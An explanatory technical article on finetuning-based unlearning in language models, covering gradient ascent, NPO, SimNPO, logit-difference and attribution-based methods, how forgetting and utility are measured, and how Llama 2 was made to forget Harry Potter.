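# Finetuning-Based Unlearning in Language Models: Harry Potter, Invented Authors and Hazardous Knowledge

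## What does it mean for a language model to unlearn something?

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain material. For a large language model, that material might be a private person's medical history, the text of a copyrighted novel, or knowledge that would help someone build a biological weapon. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) traces the interest in unlearning to around 2016, when experts began to ask how a company could honour Europe's "right to be forgotten" after training a model on someone's data.

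A fact in a language model is hard to delete because, unlike a record in a database, it has no known location. Training spreads its effects across billions of numbers, called weights, and the same weights serve many unrelated facts. Researchers therefore mostly attempt unlearning by finetuning, which is further training of an already trained model on a comparatively small dataset. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey by Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, reports that methods that adjust the weights in this way now dominate the field.

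### Predictions, losses and gradient steps

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes a raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. Eldan and Russinovich (2023) finetuned a model to forget the Harry Potter novels. *Who's Harry Potter?*, their paper, lists the model's probabilities for the token that follows "Harry Potter studies". Before unlearning, "magic" was the most likely at 22.4%, followed by "at" at 16.7%. After 120 steps of finetuning, the probability of "magic" was zero to four decimal places, and "the" was the most likely at 57.4%.

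During training, the model predicts each next token of a text, and the loss measures how far off its predictions are. The usual measure is cross-entropy loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual next token, averaged over the text. If the next token is "magic", a probability of 22.4% gives a loss of 1.50 for that token, a probability of 1.6% gives 4.14, and a probability of 100% gives 0.

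The gradient records, for every weight, how fast the loss would rise if that weight grew slightly. A gradient step moves all the weights a little in the opposite direction:

θ_new = θ_old − η∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the weights, L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and η is the learning rate, which sets the step size. Pretraining, the first and longest phase, repeats such steps over trillions of tokens. Finetuning uses the same procedure on less text, and finetuning-based unlearning keeps the procedure but changes the loss.

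A language model passes text through a stack of layers to produce logits. Each layer computes a long list of numbers for each token, called its activations. Activations change with the input, while weights stay fixed after training, so researchers can use activations to study what the model is computing about a particular sentence. Some unlearning methods act directly on activations.

Researchers use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far apart two models' predictions are. If one model gives each possible next token x the probability P(x) and another gives it Q(x), the divergence is the sum over all tokens of P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)). It is zero when the two models agree exactly. It is not a true distance, because it depends on the order in which the models are compared. If there are only two possible tokens, and P splits its probability 50–50 while Q splits it 90–10, the divergence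 from P to Q is 0.51, but from Q to P it is 0.37. *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* (2025) uses KL divergence itself as a loss, to pull one model's predictions towards those of a reference model. Other methods penalise KL divergence from the starting model (the model before unlearning), to keep finetuning from changing too much.

### Exact and approximate unlearning

The forget set is the text or questions whose content the model should lose. The retain set is the text or questions on which its performance should stay the same. The standard of comparison is a retrained model, one trained without the forget set, because it shows what the model would have been like if it had never seen that data.

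*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) states this formally. Let D be all the training data and F the forget set. Unlearning is exact if the models it produces follow the same probability distribution as models trained from scratch on D without F. The definition compares distributions because training involves chance, for instance in the order of the examples, so two runs on identical data end with different weights. The simplest way to achieve exact unlearning is to retrain without F.

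Approximate unlearning requires only that the two distributions be within some tolerance of each other, measured in either the model's weights or its behaviour. One common version, borrowed from the privacy literature, sets the tolerance with two small numbers, ε and δ. For any set of possible outcomes, the probability that unlearning produces one of them may be at most e^ε times the probability under retraining, plus δ, and the same must hold with unlearning and retraining swapped. If ε is 0.1 and δ is zero, any outcome can be at most about 10.5% more likely under one procedure than under the other.

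Few unlearning methods for language models come with a proof of this kind. Bogen and colleagues note that nearly all provable methods were developed for older forms of machine learning, such as classifiers, and do not carry over directly to language models. In practice, "approximate" usually means that a finetuned model looks similar to a retrained one on some tests. Shankar and colleagues conclude that none of the method families in their survey produces a model equivalent to a retrained one.

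Exact unlearning can take less computation than full retraining. A developer can divide the training data into separate portions, save intermediate copies of the model, and later retrain only the part that a deletion affects. Shankar and colleagues judge the overhead too high at the scale of large language models. The developer must also set this up before training and cannot add it to an ordinarily trained model later.

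People settle for approximate unlearning because retraining a model takes far more computation than finetuning it. Meta's paper *Llama 2* (2023) gives 184,320 GPU-hours for pretraining the version with 7 billion weights, Llama-2-7B, which would take 21 years on one GPU. Eldan and Russinovich finetuned the chat version of the same model to remove Harry Potter. Their abstract gives about one GPU-hour for this, although their introduction mentions roughly 30 minutes on four GPUs, which is two GPU-hours. On either figure, pretraining took around a hundred thousand times as many GPU-hours. The difference matters more if deletion requests keep arriving, since retraining would require another full run for each request or batch.

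Developers also have alternatives to finetuning that leave the weights unchanged or act before training begins. A developer can add a standing instruction to every prompt telling the model to avoid a subject, but Bogen and colleagues describe such instructions as generally imprecise. An output filter can check each answer and block unwanted content before the user sees it, but anyone who downloads a model with public weights can run it without the filter. A developer can also remove unwanted text from the training data, if they can identify it before training begins.

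### Removing data and removing a capability

"Unlearning" can mean removing the influence of particular data, as when a person asks a company to delete her records or a publisher objects to the use of a book. It can also mean removing a capability, such as the ability to answer questions about dangerous pathogens, regardless of which texts the model learned it from.

For the first aim, a retrained model is a clear standard because someone can, at least in principle, list the documents to leave out of the retraining. The standard can also be demanding. Yoon and colleagues imagine a developer who trained a model, without permission, on mathematical reasoning produced by another company's system, and who must later make the model unlearn it. Making the model fail on those particular problems would not be enough. If the data had improved the model's mathematics in general, the model would have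 to lose that improvement too, because a model retrained without the data would never have had it.

The same standard permits more than many people expect, because a model can still complete some passages that were deleted from its training data. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, trained models of up to 2.8 billion weights from scratch. To find memorised passages, they gave a model the first 25 tokens of a passage and checked whether it produced the next 25 word for word. They then deleted the memorised passages from the training data and trained new models from scratch. When they removed only exact copies, the new models still completed about 40% of the deleted passages. When they removed partial matches as well, the share fell to about 1%. Many of the passages that the new models still completed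 had near-duplicates elsewhere in the data, and others were so regular, such as counting sequences, that a model could continue them without having seen them.

So even retraining does not guarantee that a model will never produce the deleted words, and how much it achieves depends on what counts as a copy. Invented facts do not fully avoid the problem. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) built the *TOFU* test around 200 fictitious authors so that researchers could control exactly where a model learned about each one. Yet according to *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025), a model trained on only some of these authors still correctly answered a considerable portion of the questions about the rest, perhaps because the profiles resemble one another. Yoon and colleagues do not regard such answers as a failure of unlearning. In their view,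 unlearning is meant to remove the influence of the forget set, and a model may keep using what it learned legitimately from other text.

That reply works for a deletion request but works badly for hazardous knowledge, where the developer wants the capability gone and cares little which documents supplied it. Suppose a developer retrains a model without a hundred virology papers, but textbooks and reviews in the remaining data teach much the same thing. The retrained model keeps the capability, and so would any unlearned model that matched it perfectly. Widening the forget set can remove too much. Bogen and colleagues point out that a high-school chemistry curriculum contains enough to derive the formulas of toxic molecules, but removing all high-school chemistry would take away a great deal that nobody wants to lose. There is no obvious place to stop, and each choice yields a different retrained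 model. *The Erasure Illusion* (2025) makes a similar point: when the target is knowledge, the forget set is often only a partial proxy for what people want to remove.

Copyright doesn't fit neatly under either aim. *The Erasure Illusion* groups it with safety, since a rights holder may object to anything a model derived from a work, whereas a request to remove one book from the training data looks like ordinary deletion. Bogen and colleagues give an example from image generation that shows why the distinction matters. The CommonCanvas model was trained only on images with Creative Commons licences, but it could still draw something resembling Mickey Mouse because the data included people's own photographs of the character.

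Yoon and colleagues propose using "machine unlearning" only for the removal of specified data and calling the rest suppression, editing or alignment. They have a point about the evidence, since a low score on hazardous questions doesn't show much about how similar a model is to a retrained one. But researchers have kept using the term more broadly. A month later, *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly* (2026) still defined unlearning as the targeted removal of specific knowledge.

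### Measuring forgetting and usefulness

Whatever the aim, researchers judge each unlearning method on two axes, which Maini and colleagues call forget quality and model utility. They need both because a model that produces gibberish reveals nothing about the forget set, while an unaltered model still performs well on everything else. A method can fail by leaving knowledge that comes back when someone rephrases the question (under-forgetting, in the terms of *Forget Narrowly, Retain Broadly*) or by damaging unrelated knowledge (over-forgetting). Over-forgetting is harder to rule out because no test can cover every fact outside the target.

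Unlearning can damage a model's other abilities, as results in *Forgetting-MarI* (2025) show. The experiment removed material about three Harry Potter characters, Hermione, Snape and Ron, one after another. Scores on the three ended between 10.7% and 16.0% under one baseline method, GD, and between 42.0% and 50.4% under a second, DPO, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. GD produced the lower scores but left the model barely able to predict normal English. Its perplexity on ordinary encyclopaedia text was 61,550, compared with 40.3 under DPO. Perplexity is e raised to the average cross-entropy loss, and it corresponds roughly to the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among. The GD model's score on ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, had fallen only from 44.1% to 42.8% since the first removal, so a researcher who relied on that test alone would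 have missed the damage.

A common measure for written answers is ROUGE-L recall. It finds the longest sequence of words that appears in the same order in both the model's answer and a reference answer, allowing gaps, and divides its length by the length of the reference. If the reference is "Harry studies magic at Hogwarts" and the answer is "Harry studies art at school", the shared sequence is "Harry studies at", which is three of the reference's five words, so the score is 0.6. The measure is crude, since the answer gets this score without containing either of the facts that matter, magic and Hogwarts. A score of zero also doesn't prove that unlearning succeeded, because a retrained model would often share some words with the reference, and a model that refuses every question can score close to zero without resembling a retrained model.

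Multiple-choice tests avoid the problem of wording. With four options per question, random guessing gives 25%, so a model that has lost the relevant knowledge should score about that. A score far below 25% would be suspicious, since a model can consistently avoid the right answer only if it can still distinguish it from the others. Researchers also use multiple-choice tests to measure how much general knowledge survives unlearning. They compare a model's scores before and after on MMLU (Massive Multitask Language Understanding), which has four-choice questions in 57 subjects, from school mathematics to law.

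All these tests measure the model's output, whereas a linear probe tests its internal activations. Researchers run the model on many questions, record its activations at some layer, and train a simple classifier to predict a piece of information from them, such as which of four options is correct. For each option, the classifier only computes a weighted sum of the activations, and it picks the option with the highest sum. Researchers then test it on new questions. If the model itself scores 25% but the probe does much better, the activations still contain information that the model's answers no longer show. If the probe fails, the information may still be there in a form too complicated for a linear classifier to read.

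## What happens when a model is trained to predict the unwanted text badly?

Ordinary training lowers a model's loss on a text, so the simplest way to unlearn the text is to raise the loss again. Gradient ascent does this by changing one sign in the ordinary gradient step:

θ_new = θ_old + η∇L(θ_old)

Here L is the cross-entropy loss on the forget set, and each step makes the forget set's tokens less likely. Many later methods keep this step but are designed to limit its side effects.

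In *Knowledge Unlearning for Mitigating Privacy Risks in Language Models*, Jang, Yoon and colleagues (2022) tested gradient ascent as a way to make three sizes of GPT-Neo, a family of openly available language models, forget memorised 200-token passages that an attacker could extract fairly easily. They counted the passages as forgotten, and stopped training, once the model predicted them no better on average than text it had never seen. One of their two measures was how often the model's top guess for the next token was correct. For the model with 2.7 billion weights, this fell from 93.4% to 31.0% on 32 passages, slightly below the 34.0% it reached on unseen text. Its average accuracy on nine tests of language and reasoning fell only from 52.3% to 51.9%.

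The smallest model, with 125 million weights, did worse. Its average accuracy fell from 43.4% to 39.9%, and its score on dialogue tests fell from 9.4 to 2.6. When Jang and colleagues unlearned 128 passages at once, accuracy dropped substantially at every model size, but it hardly changed when they unlearned the same passages in four groups of 32, one after another. The loss also depended on the kind of text. In the model with 1.3 billion weights, unlearning a few Enron emails lowered average accuracy by 0.4 points, while unlearning a few patent descriptions lowered it by 4.5.

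Gradient ascent looked safe on this evidence for larger models and small unlearning requests. But the results depended on stopping training in time, and the formula for the gradient shows why.

### Why gradient ascent starts slowly and never stops

Let z_v be the logit of token v and p_v its probability, and let c be the correct next token, meaning the one that actually follows in the forget set. Softmax gives

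ln p_c = z_c − ln Σ_v exp(z_v)

The derivative of ln p_c, the log probability of the correct token, is 1 − p_c with respect to that token's logit and −p_v with respect to the logit of any other token v. Gradient ascent on the loss lowers ln p_c, so it pushes the correct token's logit down in proportion to 1 − p_c and pushes every other token's logit up in proportion to that token's probability.

Gradient ascent pushes hardest on the text the model already predicts badly. When the model gives the correct token a probability of 0.99, the downward push is 0.01. When the probability has fallen to 0.01, the push is 0.99. Ordinary training uses the same formula with the opposite sign, so its push fades as the model's predictions improve.

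This makes the process uneven. For example, suppose there are only two tokens, and training adjusts their logits directly with a learning rate of 0.1. Gradient ascent needs a little over 500 steps to bring the correct token from 99% to 50%, but only about 28 more to bring it from 50% to 1%. After that, the gap between the two logits keeps growing by almost 0.2 per step. The loss, −ln p, grows without limit as p approaches zero.

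In a real model, each training step changes weights that are also used to predict other text, so continued training damages unrelated predictions. The model drifts far from where it started and begins to write gibberish. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) call this catastrophic collapse. When they unlearned 1% of a set of invented authors, forgetting was best after six gradient steps and then got sharply worse. They found that the best time to stop varied from case to case with no clear pattern.

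*Towards Robust and Parameter-Efficient Knowledge Unlearning for LLMs* (Cha, Cho and colleagues, 2024) derives the same formula and adds two reasons for the gibberish. Gradient ascent raises the logits of all the other tokens in the vocabulary, whether or not they would make a sensible sentence. Some passages also take fewer steps to forget than others, and gradient ascent keeps raising the loss on those while the model is still forgetting the rest.

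Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Unlearning Objectives*, describe the same problem another way. The gradient of ln p is the gradient of p divided by p, so a token's influence on the weights grows as its probability shrinks. This agrees with the formula above, because the derivative of p with respect to the token's logit is p(1 − p), and dividing by p leaves 1 − p. Their remedy, weighted gradient ascent, multiplies each token's term by p^α, where α is a positive number chosen by the developer. If the weight is treated as a constant when taking the gradient, the push on the correct logit becomes p^α(1 − p). With α = 1 and p = 0.01, that is about 0.01 instead of 0.99.

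Wang and colleagues also propose a way to see where the damage occurs during training. At each step, they take the gradient of the unlearning loss and the gradient of the model's performance on some chosen text, multiply the two weight by weight, and add up the products. The step should improve performance on that text if the total is positive and harm it if the total is negative. For gradient ascent on Llama-2-7B, the total for text the model was supposed to keep became negative on a similar scale to the total for the forget set. The effect was largest in the model's early layers, which they associate with general knowledge.

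### Gradient difference, KL penalties and "I don't know" answers

The obvious response is to train on some retain data at the same time. Gradient difference adds the ordinary loss on the retain set:

L_GD = E_F[ln p_θ(y|x)] − λE_R[ln p_θ(y|x)]

In this formula, x is a question or the opening of a text, y is the answer or continuation, and p_θ(y|x) is the probability that the current model gives to all of y. E_F and E_R are averages over the forget set and the retain set. Training lowers L_GD, so the first term is gradient ascent and the second is ordinary training. The weight λ sets how much the retain set counts.

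A KL penalty ties the model's predictions on the retain set to those of the starting model, p₀:

L_KL = E_F[ln p_θ(y|x)] + λE_R[KL(p_θ(·|x) ‖ p₀(·|x))]

The ordinary loss depends only on the probability of the token that comes next in the retain set. The KL penalty covers the whole distribution, including other tokens that were plausible under the starting model, and it does not push the model to memorise the retain set more closely than before. Wang and colleagues found that both additions helped preserve retained knowledge and that the KL penalty helped more.

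Neither addition puts a limit on the gradient-ascent term, and both protect only what the retain set represents. Ji, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives*, give an example in which gradient ascent with a KL penalty makes a model forget a document about Isaac Newton. After five passes over the data, the model declined to say when Newton was born and still answered correctly about Aristotle, who was in the retain set. But it also claimed not to know when the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton was born, and he was in neither set. After ten passes, its answers about all three men broke down into the word "Christmas" repeated again and again. (Newton was born on Christmas Day.)

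Another approach avoids gradient ascent altogether by training the model to give a different answer. For each question in the forget set, the developer substitutes a reply ỹ such as "I don't know" and uses ordinary training:

L_IDK = −E_F[ln p_θ(ỹ|x)] − λE_R[ln p_θ(y|x)]

This loss cannot fall below zero, so training cannot keep lowering it forever. The generic replacement text that Eldan and Russinovich used for Harry Potter belongs to the same family of methods. But Zhang and colleagues found that models trained to say "I don't know" also said it in reply to common-sense questions. A retrained model would usually make a fluent wrong guess about someone it had never read about, rather than say "I don't know". Lu, Pan and colleagues (2026) also object on privacy grounds in *De-attribute to Forget for LLM Unlearning*, because a refusal can reveal whose data the developer removed.

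There is also evidence that the model retains the original answer. Wang and colleagues measured how much of an answer a model must be given before it can complete the rest. They tested replacement-answer training on two models with three sizes of forget set, and in all six cases the original answers were easier to extract after training than before. Their gradient analysis also shows that this training reduces the targeted knowledge only in the early steps and sometimes strengthens it later. Nothing in the loss prevents this, because it has no term that lowers the probability of the original answer.

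### Negative preference optimization

Zhang and colleagues wanted to keep the direct pressure on the original answer but make it fade. They started from DPO, or direct preference optimization. For each question x, it uses an answer y_w that people preferred and an answer y_l that they rejected, and it minimises

L_DPO = −(1/β)E[ln σ(β ln(p_θ(y_w|x)/p₀(y_w|x)) − β ln(p_θ(y_l|x)/p₀(y_l|x)))]

The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive setting. The loss falls when the preferred answer becomes more likely than it was under the starting model, or when the rejected answer becomes less likely.

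A forget set supplies answers to reject but none to prefer. Zhang and colleagues therefore drop the part with y_w, treat every forget-set answer as a rejected one, and double the loss. Let r be the answer's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the starting model. The result is negative preference optimization, or NPO:

L_NPO = (2/β)E_F[ln(1 + r^β)]

The starting model stays fixed, so the gradient of ln r is simply the gradient of ln p_θ(y|x). Differentiating the loss for one answer then gives

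∇L_NPO = [2r^β/(1 + r^β)] × ∇ln p_θ(y|x)

The last factor is the gradient-ascent gradient. NPO multiplies it by a weight that depends on how far the answer's probability has already fallen.

At the start r is 1, so the weight is 1 and NPO behaves exactly like gradient ascent. With β = 0.1, when ln r reaches −10, r^β is e^(−1), or 0.37, and the weight is 0.54. When ln r reaches −50, r^β is e^(−5), or 0.0067, and the weight is about 0.013. Because r compares whole answers, a fall of 50 in ln r for a 50-token answer means that each token is on average 37% as likely as it was. The loss falls from 13.9 at the start to 0.13 when ln r is −50, and it can never fall below zero.

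The setting β controls how soon the push fades. As β approaches zero, the weight stays close to 1 for longer, and in the limit NPO becomes gradient ascent. A large β makes the push fade early and may leave more of the answer in place.

Zhang and colleagues also prove that a model's distance from its starting point grows in proportion to the number of training steps under gradient ascent, but only with the logarithm of that number under NPO. Taking ten times as many steps moves the model about ten times as far under gradient ascent, but eventually adds only a roughly constant distance under NPO. The proof covers logistic regression, a very simple classifier, with training examples that are nearly unrelated to one another, so it explains the mechanism well but doesn't guarantee anything about a language model.

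In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with Llama-2-7B-chat, NPO was much more stable than gradient ascent and worked best when combined with the ordinary loss on the retain set. Up to a point, giving the retain loss more weight made the model more like one retrained without the forget set, even on the forgotten questions. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the retain data preserve the form of a sensible answer while NPO removes the specific facts, so the model writes a fluent sentence with the wrong name in it. Increasing the weight further made forgetting worse again.

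One weakness follows from the definition of r. An answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a few very unlikely tokens can make r so small that training stops pushing down the probability of the whole answer, including tokens that have hardly changed. Wang and colleagues tried a version that computes a separate ratio and weight for each token. In their gradient analysis, this version kept a strong effect on the forget set, while each training step did little harm to retained text.

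### SimNPO: removing the starting model from the loss

*Simplicity Prevails* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2024) argues that the starting model is a poor reference for deciding how strongly to train against each answer. During the first pass over the data, most of the weights NPO gives to examples are close to 1, whether the model knew the answer thoroughly or hardly at all. NPO therefore begins as gradient ascent and can do much of its damage to the model before the weights fall.

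Later on, the weight depends on how far an answer's probability has fallen, not on how likely the answer still is. If the current model finds two answers equally likely but the starting model had memorised one more strongly, that answer has fallen further, so its r is smaller and NPO pushes on it less. NPO also keeps pushing on answers that the starting model barely knew. Fan and colleagues found that it worked less well on the shorter half of the answers in their forget set. NPO scored 0.58 on the shorter answers and 0.81 on the longer ones, where a higher score means that a statistical test has more trouble telling the model from a retrained one.

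Deleting the starting model from the NPO weight would leave a constant, which is gradient ascent again. Fan and colleagues instead borrow from SimPO, a variant of DPO that has no reference model and divides by the length of the answer. Their method, SimNPO, minimises

L_SimNPO = −(2/β)E_F[ln σ(−(β/|y|) ln p_θ(y|x) − γ)]

where |y| is the number of tokens in the answer and γ is an optional margin that they normally set to zero. With γ = 0, the loss has the same form as NPO, except that a quantity q replaces r:

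L_SimNPO = (2/β)E_F[ln(1 + q^β)], with q = p_θ(y|x)^(1/|y|)

This q is the geometric mean of the probabilities that the current model gives to the answer's tokens. The weight on the gradient becomes 2q^β/(1 + q^β), divided by |y|. With β = 1, the weight before dividing by |y| is 0.95 when q is 0.9 and 0.18 when q is 0.1, regardless of what the starting model predicted.

ln p_θ(y|x) is a sum over tokens, so a 100-token answer contributes ten times as many terms as a 10-token answer. Dividing by length turns this sum into an average, which gives each token in a short answer more weight than each token in a long one. Fan and colleagues intended this because they expect long answers to be easier to unlearn.

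A controlled test of the explanation used a small GPT-2 model trained on random sequences of numbered states. Sequences in the retain set moved mostly among states 1 to 3, and two groups in the forget set moved among states 4 to 6 and 7 to 9. When one forget group had sequences of 20 steps and the other only 5, NPO disturbed the retained predictions more than SimNPO did by the time it had forgotten the short sequences to the level of a model retrained without the forget set. When both groups had sequences of the same length but the model had seen only one group in training, NPO again treated the two groups less evenly than SimNPO did.

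SimNPO also came closer than NPO to a retrained model on invented authors, but it still caused collateral forgetting, the loss of knowledge that unlearning was meant to preserve. Word overlap with the correct answers about retained authors fell from 0.98 to 0.54 with SimNPO and to 0.47 with NPO.

### A bounded loss and a second model

Cha and colleagues change the loss for each token. Their method, LoKU (low-rank knowledge unlearning), lowers the probability of the correct token and raises that of its strongest competitor. If p_c is the probability of the correct token and p* that of the most likely other token, the inverted hinge loss is

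L_IHL = 1 + p_c − p*

This loss always lies between 0 and 2. The downward push on the correct logit is p_c(1 − p_c + p*). If p_c is 0.99 and p* is 0.005, the push is about 0.015, so unlearning still starts slowly. Once p_c has fallen to 0.01 and p* has risen to 0.60, the push is only about 0.016, whereas under gradient ascent it would still be 0.99. The logits of the remaining tokens rise slightly while the correct token is more probable than the competitor, and fall slightly once it is less probable.

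The model therefore has a definite alternative to move towards, which should help it stay fluent. But the loss reaches its minimum only when the competitor has a probability of 1, so training favours a confident substitute, whether or not it is true.

LoKU also reduces the computation needed for unlearning by freezing the original weights and training small added matrices, a common technique called LoRA (low-rank adaptation). When Cha and colleagues combined ordinary LoRA with gradient difference, the model did not forget enough within 20 passes over the data, and stronger training damaged its other abilities. LoKU instead initializes the added matrices with the parts of the original weights that matter most for the forget set relative to the retain set, so that training begins where it can have the most effect.

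Ji and colleagues avoid gradient ascent by training a second model to do the opposite of unlearning. Their method, ULD (unlearning from logit difference), trains a small assistant to remember the forget set and to give every token the same probability on the retain set. Whenever the combined system writes a token, it subtracts the assistant's logits from those of the original model:

z_unlearned = z_original − αz_assistant

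Suppose the original model, asked to complete "Isaac Newton was a famous", gives "physicist" a logit of 6 and "painter" a logit of 2. If these were the only two options, "physicist" would have a probability of 98%. If the assistant gives them logits of 5 and 0, and α is 0.8, subtracting α times the assistant's logits leaves both at 2, and the probability of "physicist" falls to 50%. For a question about Aristotle, the assistant should give all tokens the same logit. Subtracting the same number from every logit doesn't change the probabilities, so the answer stays the same.

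Both of the assistant model's training objectives are bounded, and it needs to learn only a narrow body of text. Ji and colleagues build it from the first eight layers of Llama 2 and train fewer than 20 million additional weights, about 0.3% as many as the full model has. They report no loss of general usefulness on the invented-authors benchmark, and training took less than a third as long as with the strongest competing method. However, ULD leaves the original model unchanged, so anyone who has the weights can run it without the assistant, just as they could remove an output filter.

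### Newer methods that judge whole answers and distributions

All the methods so far, apart from training on replacement answers, lower the probability of particular tokens from the forget set. Two designs from 2026 replace that target. (RMU, an earlier method for hazardous knowledge, also departs from it by disturbing the model's internal activations.)

Lu and colleagues object that low probability is the wrong goal. Even a retrained model assigns much higher probability to some forget-set answers than to others, so there is no single value to aim for. Low probability can also favour nonsense. They used the starting model to compute the log likelihood of three answers to a question about an invented author. The starting model's own answer scored −0.007, a retrained model's plausible but wrong answer scored −1.00, and "keen keen keen keen", repeated several times over, scored −1.50. The gibberish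 would therefore count as the best answer if lower were better. This comparison illustrates the objection but doesn't prove it, because gradient ascent lowers the probability of the original answer without scoring what the model writes in its place.

Their method, DareU, does score what the model writes. It needs training data divided by owner, such as the author whom each set of questions describes. A small language model is first trained as a classifier to predict which owner's data an answer comes from. The model being unlearned then answers forget-set questions, and the classifier estimates the probability that the answers come from the owner whose data should be forgotten. In the example above, this probability was 0.9998 for the starting model's answer, 0.006 for the retrained model's and 0.28 for the gibberish, so the retrained model's answer scores best.

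DareU uses reinforcement learning to reward answers with low attribution scores, which makes the model more likely to produce them. The algorithm, proximal policy optimization, limits how far each update can change the model's probabilities. To save computation, the classifier scores the partial answer only once every few tokens. A KL penalty keeps the model's outputs on the retain set close to those of the starting model.

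DareU balances forgetting and retention better than older methods, but its forgetting is far from complete. Lu and colleagues finetuned Llama-2-7B on abstracts of scientific papers and then unlearned one subject category. Word overlap with the original text of the forgotten abstracts fell from 0.83 to 0.46, whereas retraining brought it down to 0.17. Overlap on retained abstracts fell from 0.90 to 0.70. NPO did worse on both, with 0.52 and 0.64. DareU took 1,595 seconds, compared with 49 for NPO and 7,853 for retraining, which here meant repeating only the finetuning. The classifier used for the reward receives only the text of the answers, so the model incurs no penalty for knowledge that it keeps but does not write down.

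Yang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Distinguishable Deletion*, try to combine deletion with refusal. They argue that suppressing one set of tokens leaves the freed probability to go anywhere, which can produce gibberish or invented facts, while a refusal added on top of an unchanged model leaves the knowledge available to an attacker. Their method looks at the logits of the whole vocabulary and summarises them in one number, the free energy:

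E = −T ln Σ_v exp(z_v/T)

The setting T is a positive number. Large logits give low energy, which Yang and colleagues interpret as a sign that the model has a definite answer. They take high energy as a sign that it has none and is choosing words more or less at random. When they used energy to examine earlier methods on invented authors, they found that even the strongest method had changed it very unevenly, leaving some examples under-forgotten and others over-forgotten.

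Yang and colleagues' own method trains the model to place unlearned questions on one side of an energy boundary and retained questions on the other. A question on the unlearned side triggers a refusal, so the user gets a coherent reply where other methods might produce gibberish. Computing the energy takes only one pass through the model. Across three benchmarks, they report average gains over earlier methods of 24.57% on Llama models and 33.27% on Qwen models.

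Energy is an imperfect sign of knowledge, though, because shifting all the logits equally changes the energy but not the model's probabilities. Suppose two tokens have logits of 6 and 2, and T is 1. The energy is −6.02, and the first token has a probability of 98%. Lowering both logits by 5 raises the energy to −1.02 but leaves the probability at 98%. A model could therefore cross the energy boundary and still rank its answers as before, in which case only the refusal would keep the user from getting the old answer.

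## How was Llama 2 made to forget Harry Potter?

In October 2023, Eldan and Russinovich published a method for making Llama-2-7B-chat forget the Harry Potter novels. Several sources had claimed that Meta's training data included "books3", a collection of copyrighted works that contained the series. Before unlearning, the model continued the prompt "When Harry went back to school that fall" with a detailed story set in J.K. Rowling's world. Eldan and Russinovich wanted a model that behaved as if it had never been trained on the books. They did not have Meta's training data, and they considered retraining too slow and expensive.

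Eldan and Russinovich rejected gradient ascent because it would damage the model's grasp of ordinary English. Suppose a passage reads "Harry Potter went up to him and said, 'Hello. My name is'" and the next word is "Harry". Raising the loss on that word would mostly teach the model to misunderstand "my name is". The same problem affects most words in a novel, since a model can predict them from general knowledge of the language without having read the book.

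Gradient ascent also works badly on words that do depend on the books. The starting model completes "Harry Potter's two best friends are" with either "Ron" or "Hermione" almost 100% of the time. Because the model is so confident, gradient ascent would take many steps to lower the probability of "Ron", and then "Hermione" would become the most likely word.

Eldan and Russinovich therefore looked for a plausible alternative to each token, which they defined as what a model never trained on the books would have predicted at that point. They called this the generic prediction. Since they had no such model, they estimated its predictions in two ways and combined the results.

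### Training a model to know the books better

Nobody knew a reliable way to train a model to know less about a book, so Eldan and Russinovich first did something easier and trained one to know more. They finetuned a copy of Llama 2 on the forget set in the ordinary way, for three passes over the text. This copy, the reinforced model, brings up Harry Potter with very little prompting. For example, it completes "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione, although nothing in the prompt refers to the books.

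If a token's logit rises during this extra training, the token probably has something to do with the books. The generic prediction should therefore give it a lower logit than the starting model did:

z_generic = z_start − α·ReLU(z_reinforced − z_start)

ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative numbers into zero, so the formula lowers only the logits that rose. Eldan and Russinovich set α to 5, which lowers each of those logits by five times the amount it rose.

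Take the sentence "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw" and suppose that the logits are as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Next token | Starting model | Reinforced model | Generic logit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ron | 10 | 11 | 10 − 5 × 1 = 5 |
| Hermione | 9.5 | 10.5 | 9.5 − 5 × 1 = 4.5 |
| his | 7 | 6.8 | 7 |

"His" now has the highest logit and becomes the generic prediction, perhaps as the start of "his teacher". If these were the only three tokens, its probability would rise from 3% to 82%.

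An earlier version of the formula had no ReLU and worked less well. Without it, a token whose score fell during the extra training would gain five times what it had lost. For example, the score of a word that makes no sense in the sentence might fall from 1 to −1, and the formula would then raise it to 11, above all the sensible options.

The formula can also make a name from the books more likely. Suppose the sentence ends "On his way to find", and the starting model has the same three logits as before. The reinforced model has learned more of the plot, in which Harry is looking for Hermione, so her logit rises from 9.5 to 11 while Ron's stays at 10. The generic logit for "Hermione" falls to 2 but the one for "Ron" remains 10, so the probability of "Ron" among the three tokens rises from 60% to 95%.

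A different problem arises when the prompt names a main character. The starting model then gives the answer such a high probability that further training on the books hardly changes its logits, so the formula has little to subtract.

### Replacing the names

The other way to get a generic prediction is to change the names before giving the text to the model. A model that was never trained on Harry Potter might complete "Harry Potter studies" with "art" or "at the local elementary school". The starting model should produce something similar if "Harry Potter" is replaced with "Jon".

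Eldan and Russinovich gave random passages from the forget set to OpenAI's GPT-4, a larger language model, and told it to list expressions peculiar to the books, with a generic replacement for each. Combining the lists produced a dictionary of about 1,500 entries. "Harry" became "Jon", "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy" and "Quidditch" became "Skyball". Some entries were whole phrases, such as "I solemnly swear that I am up to no good". Many replacements kept the fantasy setting, such as "magic servants" for "house-elves". This fits the aim, because a model never trained on the books would still know about magic from other stories.

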